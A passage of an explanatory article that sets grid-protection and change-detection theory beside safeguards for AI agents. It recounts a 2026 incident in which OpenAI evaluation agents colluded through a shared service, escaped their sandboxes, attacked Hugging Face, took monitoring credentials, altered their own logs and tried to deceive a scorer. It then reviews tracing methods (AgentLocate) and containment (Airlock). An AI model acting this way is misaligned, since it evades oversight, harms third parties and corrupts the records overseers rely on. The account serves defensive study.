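The rest of the system must be able to survive without the disconnected part. In Chile, the loss of two circuits split the grid within seconds, so deliberately tripping the same circuits in response to a doubtful alarm would have been just as dangerous. Fuse saving disconnects a few thousand customers at most, which has little effect on a large network.

Whether a system can survive often depends on how long the loss lasts. Suppose a direct-current grid normally supplies 4,000 megawatts to an alternating-current network at 50 hertz. When that supply stops, the network's generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation, and slow down. If nothing else responds, the frequency falls at a rate of

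lost power × normal frequency / (2 × stored energy)

If the rotating machines store 200,000 megawatt-seconds, the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second. Restoring the full supply after half a second would limit the fall to 0.25 hertz. Without that restoration, automatic load shedding set to start at 49 hertz would begin disconnecting customers after two seconds, or after one second in a network with half as much stored energy. Engineers must locate the fault, isolate it and restore the supply within that time.

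Quick restoration also requires a working power source outside the disconnected area. When a substation breaker opens to save a fuse, the network behind it stays live and can supply the line again at once. The alternating-current networks around a direct-current grid also keep running while that grid is off. Restoration was slow after the 2003 blackout because the power stations had shut down too. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force reports that some parts of the United States waited four days for power, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week.

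After a long outage, even a single local line is harder to restore, because refrigerators, heaters and pumps all start at once and cause a surge. According to GE Vernova, the current may be several times the normal peak, and still about one and a half times that peak several seconds later. GE Vernova prefers to split the line into parts automatically during a long outage and reconnect them one at a time.

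Finally, engineers or their equipment must be able to find the fault while the power is off. In a direct-current grid, the relays can record the first milliseconds of the fault and analyse them after the converters have stopped. If they recorded nothing useful, they can't collect the evidence afterwards, because switching off removes the current that would have shown where the fault was. A low-voltage test can also miss damaged insulation that breaks down only at full voltage. Engineers may then have to reconnect the sections one at a time until the fault reappears, while customers on healthy sections wait.

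## How much observation does it take to locate a problem?

A short circuit changes the current so much that a relay can usually detect it within milliseconds. Many other faults show up only in readings that also vary by chance, so a safeguard needs several observations before it can be confident that anything is wrong. It often needs many more to determine where the fault is. Statisticians have worked out the minimum for both tasks in the theory of change detection and isolation. (Isolation here means identifying the source of a change, not disconnecting it.)

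### The evidence in one observation

Suppose two pumps stand on the same steel plate, each with a vibration sensor. In normal operation, each sensor's reading varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10 units. A worn bearing in either pump raises the average reading by 8.1 units at that pump's sensor and by 5.9 at the other, because the plate carries the vibration across. One observation is one reading from each sensor.

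Suppose the sensors at pumps 1 and 2 read 12 and 4 units above normal. If the readings follow the usual bell curve, this pair is about 2.0 times as likely with a fault in pump 1 as in normal operation, and 1.7 times as likely with a fault in pump 2. The readings therefore suggest a fault but hardly favour one pump over the other.

Statisticians take the natural logarithm of such ratios so that evidence from independent observations can be added. The result is measured in nats. A ratio of 2.0 is about 0.7 nats, and a ratio of 10,000 is 9.21 nats.

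The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average evidence that one observation gives for one explanation over another when the first is true. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of observation x under the two explanations, then

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

For bell-shaped readings with equal spread, the divergence is half the square of the distance, in standard deviations, between the two averages. Across both sensors, a fault in either pump lies one standard deviation from normal operation, so the divergence is 0.5 nats. The two faults lie only about 0.32 standard deviations apart, so the divergence between them is about 0.05 nats.

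### From evidence to waiting time

The standard way to detect a change is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, procedure. It keeps a running total of the evidence that the system is faulty rather than operating normally. It resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative, so a long healthy period doesn't count against a fault that begins later. Once a fault begins, each observation raises the total by the divergence on average. The procedure raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

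With a threshold of ln γ, false alarms are on average at least γ observations apart. The detection time is then roughly

ln γ / D(fault‖normal)

If γ is 10,000, detection takes about 18 observations (9.21 / 0.5). *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025) credits Gary Lorden with showing in 1971 that no procedure can do appreciably better in the worst case when false alarms are rare.

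A monitor that took one observation per second and needed about 18 to detect a fault would raise a false alarm about every 2.8 hours. Reducing that to one a year would require about 17.3 nats of evidence, or 35 observations. Detection time grows slowly with the number of possible faults. *Sequential Change Diagnosis Revisited and the Adaptive Matrix CuSum* (Warner and Fellouris, 2022) adds the logarithm of that number to the threshold, so monitoring 100 possible faults, each 0.5 nats from normal, would raise the original 18 observations to about 28.

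Locating the fault requires ruling out every other candidate, and the most similar one takes longest to rule out. To limit the chance of identifying the wrong pump to one in ten thousand, the scheme again needs 9.21 nats of evidence, but each observation contributes only 0.05 nats.

| Task | Evidence needed | Average evidence per observation | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a fault | 9.21 nats | 0.5 nats | About 18 |
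| Telling the two pumps apart | 9.21 nats | 0.05 nats | About 184 |

Both counts start when the fault begins, so the scheme can identify the pump after about 184 observations rather than 202. Accepting a 1 per cent chance of error would reduce the number needed to 92.

### What Nikiforov and Lai proved

*A generalized change detection problem* (Nikiforov, 1995) extended Lorden's approach from detection to isolation, a problem earlier research had mostly ignored. Observations are independent and follow one known distribution until an unknown moment, then switch to one of a finite number of known alternatives. The procedure must raise an alarm and identify which alternative the observations now follow.

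The 1995 criterion requires the average time before a false alarm of any type, or before a wrong identification, to be at least γ. As γ becomes very large, the lowest possible worst-case average delay approaches

ln γ / ρ*

where ρ* is the smallest divergence of any fault from normal operation or from another fault. In the pump example ρ* is 0.05, so the result is again 184. Nikiforov also gave a procedure that reaches this limit, but its calculations grow without end as observations accumulate.

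Nikiforov's *Optimal Sequential Change Detection and Isolation* (2002) points out another weakness. The 1995 criterion limits wrong identifications only for faults present from the first observation. Nikiforov's *A simple recursive algorithm for diagnosis of abrupt changes in random signals* (2000) introduced a criterion that limits the probability of a wrong identification to β whenever the fault begins, provided there has been no false alarm. The smallest possible value of the longest average delay then approaches

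max { ln γ / ρd, ln(1/β) / ρi }

where ρd is the smallest divergence of any fault from normal operation and ρi is the smallest between two faults. This formula gives 18 and 184 separately, and the larger number determines the delay. The 2000 procedure reaches the limit with a fixed amount of calculation per observation, provided that ln γ is at least roughly as large as ln(1/β). In the example they are equal.

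Lai (2000), in *Sequential multiple hypothesis testing and efficient fault detection-isolation in stochastic systems*, dropped the assumption of independence. Lai's criterion also limits errors within a window of m observations. The probability of a false alarm in any window, and of a wrong identification in the window after a fault begins, must be at most α × m. For early faults, the minimum average delay for fault l is then about

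ln(1/α) / ρl

where ρl is the divergence of that fault from its closest rival, counting normal operation as a rival. A distinctive fault therefore has a shorter minimum delay than an ambiguous one. The window must be longer than the time needed to locate the fault. With α at one in ten thousand and a window of 200 observations, each error probability can be as high as 2 per cent.

All these formulas describe the limit as errors become very rare, and practical thresholds are somewhat higher. Tartakovsky and colleagues give the threshold for Lai's procedure as ln(2N/α) for N possible faults. For two pumps, that is 10.6 nats, which would take about 212 observations to reach.

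### Evidence from before the fault

A long healthy period can bias some isolation procedures. Suppose a single sensor monitors a pump, and a mild fault would raise the reading by one standard deviation and a severe fault by two. Healthy readings are closer to those of the mild fault, so each one adds an average of 1.5 nats to the evidence for "mild" over "severe", even though the pump has no fault.

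After 100 healthy observations the total is about 150 nats. If a severe fault then begins, each observation removes only 0.5 nats, so the misleading evidence takes about 300 observations to disappear. Meanwhile, the evidence for a mild fault over normal operation reaches 9.21 nats after about six observations. Matrix CuSum, a procedure that combines these two totals, would signal a mild fault.

Warner and Fellouris propose restarting the comparison between faults whenever the evidence for a fault over normal operation returns to zero. This discards most of the data from normal operation without slowing detection in the worst case. They prove a limit on wrong identifications only for certain starting times of the fault. They also argue that Nikiforov's proof for the 2000 procedure supports only the same kind of partial guarantee, although Nikiforov reported a guarantee for every starting time.

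### Tripping both suspects

After 18 observations, the evidence distinguishing the two pumps averages only 0.9 nats, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. If the scheme tripped only the more likely pump, it would choose wrongly about a quarter of the time. Waiting for 184 observations would nearly always identify the right pump, but the fault would continue for another 166 observations.

A scheme can trip both pumps after about 18 observations instead of waiting to locate the fault. If the fault causes £10 of damage per observation, waiting adds about £1,660 of damage. Tripping both pumps is cheaper if losing the healthy one for a while costs less than that.

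Tripping both pumps also makes the fault easier to locate. Engineers can then restart pump 2 alone and check whether it is faulty. Each observation provides 0.5 nats of evidence, so they need about 18 observations instead of 184. This works only if a faulty pump can safely run that long, since pump 2 may be the faulty one.

Detection would take 18 observations on average, but more than 30 in roughly one case in ten. For safety-critical equipment, a limit on late alarms may matter more than the average. Nikiforov notes that the International Civil Aviation Organization limits the probability that a navigation system fails to detect a fault within a fixed time.

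### The smallest sufficient set of suspects

With more than two suspects, the scheme has to decide how many to trip. The smallest sufficient set is the smallest group of suspects that contains the fault with a required probability. Assuming that exactly one suspect has the fault, the probability for suspect i is

wᵢ × exp(Lᵢ) / Σ wⱼ × exp(Lⱼ)

where wᵢ is the probability of a fault there before the observations and Lᵢ is the evidence for it over normal operation, in nats. The scheme ranks the suspects by probability and adds them to the set, starting with the likeliest, until the total reaches the required level.

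Suppose the plant has three more pumps further away and all five were equally likely to fail. After 18 observations, the evidence might look like this.

| Suspect | Evidence behind pump 1 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump 1 | 0 nats | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Pump 2 | 0.9 nats | 28.8% | 99.5% |
| Pump 3 | 5 nats | 0.48% | 99.98% |
| Pump 4 | 8 nats | 0.02% | Over 99.99% |
| Pump 5 | 12 nats | Under 0.001% | 100% |

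A scheme that requires 99 per cent would trip two pumps, one that requires 99.9 per cent would trip three, and one that requires 99.99 per cent would trip four. (A distance relay's estimate of 95 kilometres, which fits faults on two different lines, also leaves a set of suspects.)

The scheme can also wait until the set of candidates is acceptably small. The evidence against pump 3 grows by about 0.28 nats per observation, so after about 33 observations pumps 1 and 2 would have a combined probability of 99.99 per cent. Telling those two apart would take far longer.

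The set also depends on the starting probabilities. If pump 2 were old and five times as likely to fail as each of the others, the same readings would make it the leading suspect, at 67 per cent.

### Measuring at the boundary

When two measurements vary independently, their divergences add, as in Warner and Fellouris's example of separate data channels. A new sensor therefore helps most if it responds differently to the possible sources that are hardest to tell apart.

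Suppose engineers fit a third sensor between the two pumps to measure which way the vibration travels. Its average reading is zero in normal operation, half a standard deviation above zero when pump 1 is faulty, and half a standard deviation below zero when pump 2 is faulty. The two faults are therefore one standard deviation apart on this sensor, which adds 0.5 nats to the divergence between them.

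| Sensors | Divergence from normal | Divergence between pumps | Observations to detect | Observations to locate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at each pump | 0.5 | 0.05 | 18 | 184 |
| With a weak boundary sensor (±0.2 standard deviations) | 0.52 | 0.13 | 18 | 71 |
| With a stronger boundary sensor (±0.5 standard deviations) | 0.625 | 0.55 | 15 | 17 |

The stronger sensor speeds up detection only slightly but makes locating the problem about eleven times as fast. There is little reason for a scheme with this sensor to trip both pumps.

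Differential protection is an extreme case, because a single measurement can be enough to locate a fault. Suppose a fault inside a section produces a difference of 2,000 amperes between the currents at its two ends, and the measuring error has a standard deviation of 50 amperes. That difference is 40 standard deviations from the value expected in a healthy section, so one measurement gives 800 nats of evidence that the fault is in that section.

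Waiting may not help without a suitable measurement. Nikiforov applies the theory to satellite navigation, where a receiver must calculate four unknowns: its position in three dimensions and the error of its own clock. Six satellites therefore provide two spare measurements for checking the others. Five satellites would provide only one, and an error of unknown size in any satellite's signal could produce the same change in that spare measurement. The receiver could detect the fault but could not determine which signal was wrong until the satellites moved.

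### Conditions behind the figures

The calculation assumes that the distribution of readings under each fault is known. Lai, in *Sequential analysis* (2001), calls this assumption "too restrictive" in practice, but still uses the resulting minimum delays as benchmarks. If the worn bearing produced only half the expected vibration, the divergences would fall to a quarter, and even a scheme designed for the weaker pattern would need about 74 observations to detect the fault and 737 to locate it. A CUSUM designed for the full-strength fault would do worse, because its total would no longer rise on average and would reach the threshold only through a chance run of high readings.

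Independence matters because repeated readings may contain the same error. If vibration noise changes so slowly that ten successive readings are worth only one independent reading, the scheme needs about 1,840 readings instead of 184. Lai's theory allows for dependence, but the divergence is then harder to calculate. A constant error is worse because averaging cannot remove it. If a distance relay is set with the wrong line impedance, every reading puts the fault in the wrong place.

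However, dependence between suspects can be useful. In *Joint Sequential Detection and Isolation for Dependent Data Streams* (2022), a scheme can use one group of data streams to detect a problem in a unit and another group to decide whether that unit is responsible.

The example also assumes a single fault. Five pumps give five possible answers if only one can fail, but 31 if any combination can, and ten pumps give 1,023. Warner and Fellouris report that simultaneous faults make identification much harder for existing procedures, even with only two data channels. When both channels are faulty, the data partly resemble a fault in just one, so a procedure may identify one and miss the other. The probabilities in the five-pump table would not hold if several pumps could fail at once, because they assume that evidence for one pump counts against the rest.

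The theory only partly covers a deliberate opponent. Nikiforov chose worst-case criteria partly because someone might time a fault to do the most harm, but the theory still assumes that the fault produces one of the expected patterns. An opponent who knows how the monitor works could keep the readings close to normal. If that reduced the divergence from 0.5 to 0.01 nats, detection would take about 921 observations instead of 18. The opponent could also imitate another suspect's fault, and further observations would then strengthen the evidence for the wrong answer.

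## How fast do problems spread among AI agents, and how well can their source be found?

A safeguard needs a wide trip only when it can neither wait nor find the source of a problem. With AI agents, that depends on how fast problems spread among them and how accurately someone can trace the source. A July 2026 incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI attacked another company provides unusually detailed evidence about speed. Evidence about tracing comes mainly from experiments on the records of failed tasks.

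### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had turned off some of its usual safeguards so the results would show the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the agents shared an internal service for installing software. They found ways to leave messages for one another there, and later to reach the internet through it. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

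Two reports from August 2026 describe what happened. OpenAI's technical report covers the attack and the company's response, while METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on the agents. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, took no payment for the work, but OpenAI chose which dates METR could examine and could remove confidential details.

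| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym but let the run continue |
| 5–6 July | After the shared service fails, OpenAI takes it offline and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | The evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and start new message boards |
| 11–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that someone has broken into its systems |
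| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents with the attack |

Agents began leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this around 26 May, about a month before the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warnings.

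### How quickly the agents joined in

The main message board began late on 8 July, when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted on the board, so the number had doubled about every half hour. Growth then slowed, and only 76 agents had posted after six hours, but more joined as OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

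The attack itself spread within a day. At 04:38 on 11 July, an agent made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data, and 26 minutes later the company's credentials were on the message board. METR found that the share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. An agent first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator access to several groups of the company's machines.

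A safeguard therefore had hours to act, whereas a relay has a fraction of a second. Other systems may give a safeguard much less time. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) tested a smart-home service in which the next harmful command typically came 7.6 seconds after the alert.

### Recognising the danger

By 27 June, OpenAI's responders had traced the activity to ExploitGym, so they could have stopped that evaluation without knowing which agents were responsible. The staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary, and the agents continued for another week, until their activity overloaded the shared service. OpenAI says that even during the repair on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were.

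Resuming the evaluation was like reclosing a breaker onto a permanent fault, because the repair had dealt with the service and erased the old messages but left the agents' behaviour unchanged. Most of the agents in the later attack came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while an earlier message board was in use. OpenAI believes this training had reinforced the habit of communicating through improvised channels. The new agents were exchanging messages again about 20 hours after the first of them started.

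OpenAI took far longer to recognise the danger than to locate it. The longest delay, more than eight days, was between the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data and the alert of 19 July, which concerned activity inside OpenAI's own network. OpenAI then took another 5 hours and 34 minutes to trace the alert and begin stopping the evaluation.

Five and a half hours was still long enough for the agents to read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, take control of the machine outside their container and create an administrator account while responders investigated. Some of the secrets were credentials for the monitoring tool. Because agents can obtain such credentials and short circuits cannot, a safeguard over AI agents has to protect its own equipment in a way that a relay does not.

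OpenAI and Hugging Face established the link between them by comparing evidence. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on an outside service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it already had. Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. As with measurements from the two ends of a power line, neither company's evidence had been enough on its own.

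OpenAI has since set a time limit for such decisions. Its monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something suspicious. Staff responding to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI has thus chosen in advance to favor dependability over security when staff are still unsure.

A pause within an hour would have been fast enough to prevent most of the damage in July. If the process had started with the first disclosure at 04:38, the pause would have come at 05:38. The credentials would already have been on the message board, but the agents did not run a command on Hugging Face's servers until ten and a half hours later.

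The calculation assumes that a monitor detects the problem immediately. OpenAI says its current system, which examines the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made that estimate, so the estimate is weaker evidence than a test on an unfamiliar problem.

### How much OpenAI shut down

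OpenAI responded with increasingly wide shutdowns. On 19 July responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs, and by the next day they had blocked the evaluation from starting anywhere. They also cut off outbound network access for all work in the affected research environment, including work unrelated to the attack.

By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all work with the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and other models derived from it, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

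These steps stopped many agents that nobody had connected with the attack, but a narrower trip could have missed part of the problem. On 19 July, agents from a different model, working in a separate run, found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Stopping only the agents that had attacked Hugging Face would have left the keys and the new agents in place.

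OpenAI could shut down so much because its products did not depend on the research environment. The company reports no effect on customer data or on the availability of its services. The disruption therefore fell on research, and OpenAI gives no figure for it.

OpenAI is restoring work gradually, approving each type separately, with restrictions on network access and additional monitoring. It did not automatically allow even lower-risk cyber evaluations to resume, and it moved the research model into restricted storage. It is also developing controls that would let staff halt evaluations by type of work, agent or task, which would allow narrower trips in future.

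The incident suggests that a trip could be narrowed by task. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task in this group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task outside it. Halting only the agents working on these tasks would have stopped many of those most likely to be involved, while leaving more than three-quarters of the tasks running. It would not have stopped every participant, though, and OpenAI published this pattern only after the attack.

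### Reconstructing who did what

Getting a more precise answer took METR a lot of work. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions. Many records ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes, so the investigators had other AI agents do much of the reading. This used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI.

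With these records, METR could identify the agent that started the main message board, the one that found working Hugging Face credentials and the one that first ran commands on the company's servers. It also tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them, and concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

The reconstruction was less reliable than it might seem from these figures. Parts of many records were missing, and METR had to estimate when individual actions took place. The AI agents doing the analysis also made mistakes. In one case, they overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

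Agents had also altered results in at least 96 records, so that the record showed one command while the computer had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, but it could not rule out subtler examples.

Knowing which agent started the board also does not fully explain the incident. Other agents had independently started a different board about five hours earlier, so stopping that agent would probably not have prevented the spread. The impossible tasks, the shared service and the model's training all contributed.

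The two reports differ even on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online, whereas METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could deceive it. A wide trip could have stopped the attack without anyone knowing the motive, but preventing another attack requires a better explanation of this one.

### What it means to find the source

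Researchers have tried to automate the search for the source. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, define the task as naming the agent responsible for a failure and the step at which it made the decisive mistake. The decisive step is

t* = the earliest step t for which correcting only step t would make the failed task succeed

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. In the earlier example of four agents preparing a sales message, the first agent supplies a false figure. Correcting that figure would save the message, and so would having the second agent spot the error and replace the figure, but the first agent's step is decisive because it came earlier.

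This definition fails when either of two errors would spoil the result on its own. Suppose the first agent supplies a false figure and the third independently writes the wrong currency. Correcting either step alone still leaves a faulty message, so no single step is decisive. The July incident would be hard to fit to this definition because it had several contributing causes.

The main dataset for tracing failures to their source, Who&When, contains 184 failed tasks. Software generated the agent teams in 126 cases, which average 8.6 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built teams and average 50 steps. Each case includes the full conversation, the correct answer, and a label naming the responsible agent and the decisive step. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that people often disagree about where a failure began, so these labels are uncertain.

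### AgentLocate

In Xia and colleagues' method, AgentLocate, a language model called the Judge reads the record and names an agent and a step. Three other models, the Evaluators, then read the same record and the Judge's answer, and each gives its own answer with reasons and a confidence between 0 and 1. AgentLocate adds up the confidence behind each answer and chooses the one with the highest total. If two Evaluators choose step 4 with confidences of 0.6 and 0.5, and the third chooses step 7 with 0.9, AgentLocate chooses step 4, by 1.1 to 0.9.

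AgentLocate uses these votes and reasons to train the Judge further. When a new failure occurs, it uses only the trained Judge. The Judge can read the whole record at once, or one step at a time, stopping at the first step it labels decisive. The table gives the results on the test cases for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Records | How the Judge reads them | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
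| Short, about 9 steps | All at once | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| Short, about 9 steps | Step by step | 69.0% | 33.3% |
| Long, about 54 steps | All at once | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| Long, about 54 steps | Step by step | 50.0% | 37.5% |

An earlier method that uses the same model without the extra training found the correct agent in 31.0 per cent of cases and the correct step in 19.0 per cent when it read short records all at once. AgentLocate is clearly better on such records, but a safeguard that halted the agent AgentLocate named would still halt the wrong one nearly a third of the time.

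Judging by the percentages, there were only 42 short and 24 long test cases, so small differences mean little. The 16.7 per cent for long records is 4 correct answers out of 24, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 36 per cent. Xia and colleagues state that AgentLocate beats every other method at naming the agent on long records. But in their own results with GPT-4o reading all at once, the earlier method scored 58.3 per cent and AgentLocate 54.2, a difference of one case.

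Accuracy in identifying the agent was similar in a larger test. On 600 cases from Aegis-Bench, a dataset into which researchers deliberately inserted errors, AgentLocate identified the correct agent 55 to 60 per cent of the time with the same small model. It identified both the agent and the type of error in only 10.5 to 11.5 per cent of cases.

Adding Evaluators does not steadily improve the results. On the short records, accuracy in naming the agent rose from 35.7 per cent with one Evaluator to 69.0 with three, then fell to 52.4 with five and rose to 66.7 with seven. Some of this variation is probably due to chance. The Evaluators also use the same underlying model as the Judge and see its answer before giving their own, so they may repeat its mistakes, much as three relays with the same wrong setting would all make the same error.

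### Long records

Accuracy falls sharply as the hand-built teams' records get longer. The table shows the results when the Judge reads the whole record at once, given as numbers of cases converted from percentages.

| Length of record | Cases | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3,000 tokens | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3,000 to 5,200 tokens | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 5,200 to 12,000 tokens | 6 | 4 | 0 |
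| Over 12,000 tokens | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Six cases per row are too few for precise rates, but it is discouraging that the correct step was not found in any of the 12 longest records. Many agents in the July incident had records of more than a million tokens, over 80 times the 12,000 tokens at which the last group begins.

An approximate step might still be useful. On the short records, AgentLocate came within two steps of the correct one in 28 of 42 cases. But that range covers five steps, more than half of an average record in that group, so a guess near the middle would often succeed too. On the long records, the methods that Xia and colleagues tested often missed by more than 30 steps.

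Errors also tend to become visible only after the step that caused them. The methods for tracing errors most often blamed agents that check results or search the web. These agents usually act late, when an earlier mistake first becomes obvious. But they are also among the most frequent true causes, so a safeguard cannot ignore them.

### From finished records to live systems

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle to using these methods than speed. Xia and colleagues report that AgentLocate took 317 seconds on the short records and 315 seconds on the long ones, including training. If these are totals for the test cases, they amount to about 8 and 13 seconds per case. AgenTracer, which replays altered versions of a record to see whether the outcome changes, took almost two hours. AgentLocate could therefore answer well within OpenAI's 30-minute limit, at least for records of this length, but its answer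 would often be wrong.

All these tests use finished records of tasks known to have failed. In a live system, a safeguard must first decide whether there is a problem, while the agents are still working. Reading step by step is closer to this, because the Judge is given only what has happened so far. But the test contains no successful tasks, so it does not measure how often the Judge would blame an agent that had done nothing wrong.

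Even at a low rate, false accusations would add up over a long task. If the Judge wrongly objected to 2 per cent of sound steps, and its errors were independent, it would object at least once in about 64 per cent of healthy 50-step tasks. A safeguard that halted an agent at every objection would interrupt most of these tasks.

The tests also assume that the records are accurate. Xia and colleagues study accidental mistakes, and their method cannot check a record against what the computer did. The altered records from July would give such a method false evidence, even if it used a stronger language model to read them.

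## Can a group of AI agents be given a measured boundary?

Differential protection relies on the conservation of charge, but nothing similar holds for AI agents. An agent can read one message and send a hundred, and a false figure stays where it was when others copy it. Comparing how much goes into a group of agents with how much comes out therefore doesn't show whether one of them is faulty.

However, a safeguard can record everything that passes between the agents. Once an alert identifies a faulty output, the record shows which agents read it, which agents read their work, and so on. The edge of that group is a boundary where the safeguard can cut those agents off from the rest. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends this approach, called taint tracing, in which each piece of data carries a tag showing its origin. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) links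 it to information-flow control, a branch of computer security dating from the 1970s.

A differential relay both detects and locates a fault, but a provenance record can only help locate one, so something else has to raise the alert. Airlock, described in a preprint by Zhan and colleagues, is the fullest attempt so far to build such a boundary.

### Recording who read what

Airlock places a small checkpoint program at every site where agents work. The agents have no passwords for devices or the message system, so their messages and actions must go through the checkpoint. It blocks any action outside an agent's permissions. An agent that delegates a task can pass on only permissions it already has.

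Each checkpoint keeps a journal of these events in order and sends it to a central coordinator, which combines the journals into a provenance record. When an alert names a faulty output, the coordinator traces forward from it. Work is tainted if it used the faulty output directly, or if it used other tainted work at a time when

time the other work became tainted ≤ time of use

In the earlier example of four agents preparing a sales message, suppose the second agent reads the false figure at 10:05. If the third agent read the second's analysis at 10:00, its report is still sound, but everything it writes after rereading the analysis at 10:10 is tainted.

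The record also connects successive steps in a conversation, because an agent may remember what it read earlier. The checkpoint treats every input as used unless the agent declares which ones it used.

Zhan and colleagues reviewed seven frameworks and protocols for building agent systems. Most offer some way to stop agents or tasks, but none can find the agents that have read a faulty output.

### Quarantine or the cheapest cut

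Airlock's default response is full quarantine. It pauses all tainted work, blocks that work's outgoing actions, and holds every output and pending action that the fault has reached, while other agents continue working.

Quarantine can stop more than necessary. In one test system, a corrupted schedule enters the memory of a smart-home assistant that answers questions and controls a lamp. Airlock could protect the lamp by pausing the assistant, withdrawing its permission to control the lamp, or blocking lamp commands from every agent.

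The minimum-cost cut, the alternative to quarantine, chooses the set of controls that separates tainted work from every protected action with the smallest estimated loss of healthy work. Suppose the estimated loss is 5 for pausing the assistant, 1 for withdrawing one lamp permission and 8 for blocking the lamp for everyone. Airlock would withdraw the permission. If the assistant could also instruct six other agents with lamp permissions, withdrawing all seven permissions would bring the loss to 7, so Airlock would pause the assistant instead.

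A control is useful only if it acts in time. Airlock counts a control as stopping an action only if

current time + 0.05 s + control delay < time of the action

With the usual control delay of 0.4 seconds, the action must be more than 0.45 seconds away. This allowance is like a grading margin because both leave time for a control to work.

The cut protects only what the operators have listed. In the smart-home test, they had listed the lamp but not the assistant's answers. When the alert came late, the assistant still gave about 33 tainted answers per run under the cut, as many as with no safeguard. Quarantine prevented them by silencing the assistant.

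### Fence, then prune

The agents keep working while the coordinator decides what to cut, and their journals arrive from different sites at different times. An agent at a distant site may have read the faulty output just before the alert. If its journal has not arrived, the agent looks healthy to the coordinator, and releasing it could let a harmful action through.

Airlock therefore starts the minimum-cost cut with a fence. It applies a first cut and labels all the work the fault could still reach, so the checkpoints hold any new action from that work. If the first cut might be too late for some action, Airlock also holds everything leaving the tainted area.

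The coordinator then confirms the boundary. Each checkpoint reports the position in its journal where it applied the controls. The coordinator reads each journal up to the reported position, updates the set of tainted work and checks that no route remains from that work to a protected action.

Airlock prunes only after that. It recalculates the minimum cut from the updated record and releases the holds outside that cut, as long as each release keeps the tainted work separated from the protected actions. If part of the record is missing, Airlock releases nothing.

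Zhan and colleagues prove that no tainted action can reach a protected target after the boundary is confirmed. The proof assumes that the alert correctly identifies the origin and that every relevant action passes through a checkpoint. It does not cover harmful actions taken between the alert and the confirmation.

The labels matter because they cover work not yet tainted. In 400 runs of an abstract model, labelling only the area immediately around the fault allowed 31 harmful actions after confirmation, while the full procedure allowed none.

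In 279 test runs that reached a confirmed boundary, the median time was 0.18 seconds, and 90% took no more than 0.55 seconds. A differential relay is about nine times as fast as the median. But in the smart-home service, 7.6 seconds typically passed before the next harmful command, so Airlock had plenty of time.

### How much healthy work survived

The main comparison used seven workflows, each with seven agents at three sites. Zhan and colleagues ran each workflow three times with an early alert and three times with a late one, for 42 runs in total. The agents were simple programs following fixed plans rather than language models, so every safeguard faced the same fault and messages. A run counted as clean if no tainted action reached a protected target after the alert.

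| Response | Clean runs | Median healthy work kept without redoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty agent's output | 0 of 42 | 100% |
| Cancel the faulty agent | 12 of 42 | 94% |
| Cancel everything | 42 of 42 | 0% |
| Return to an earlier saved state and rerun | 18 of 18 | 16% |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 42 of 42 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum-cost cut | 42 of 42 | 100% |

The first three responses use A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents. The fourth uses LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows, and covers fewer runs. Cancelling the faulty agent usually failed because other agents had already read its output. Rerunning from a saved state eventually finished the healthy work but repeated 25 external actions, which could be serious if an action were a payment.

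The difference between Airlock's two responses is less certain than it looks from the medians. In matched runs, the cut kept only 2.9 percentage points more work on average, which could easily be due to chance.

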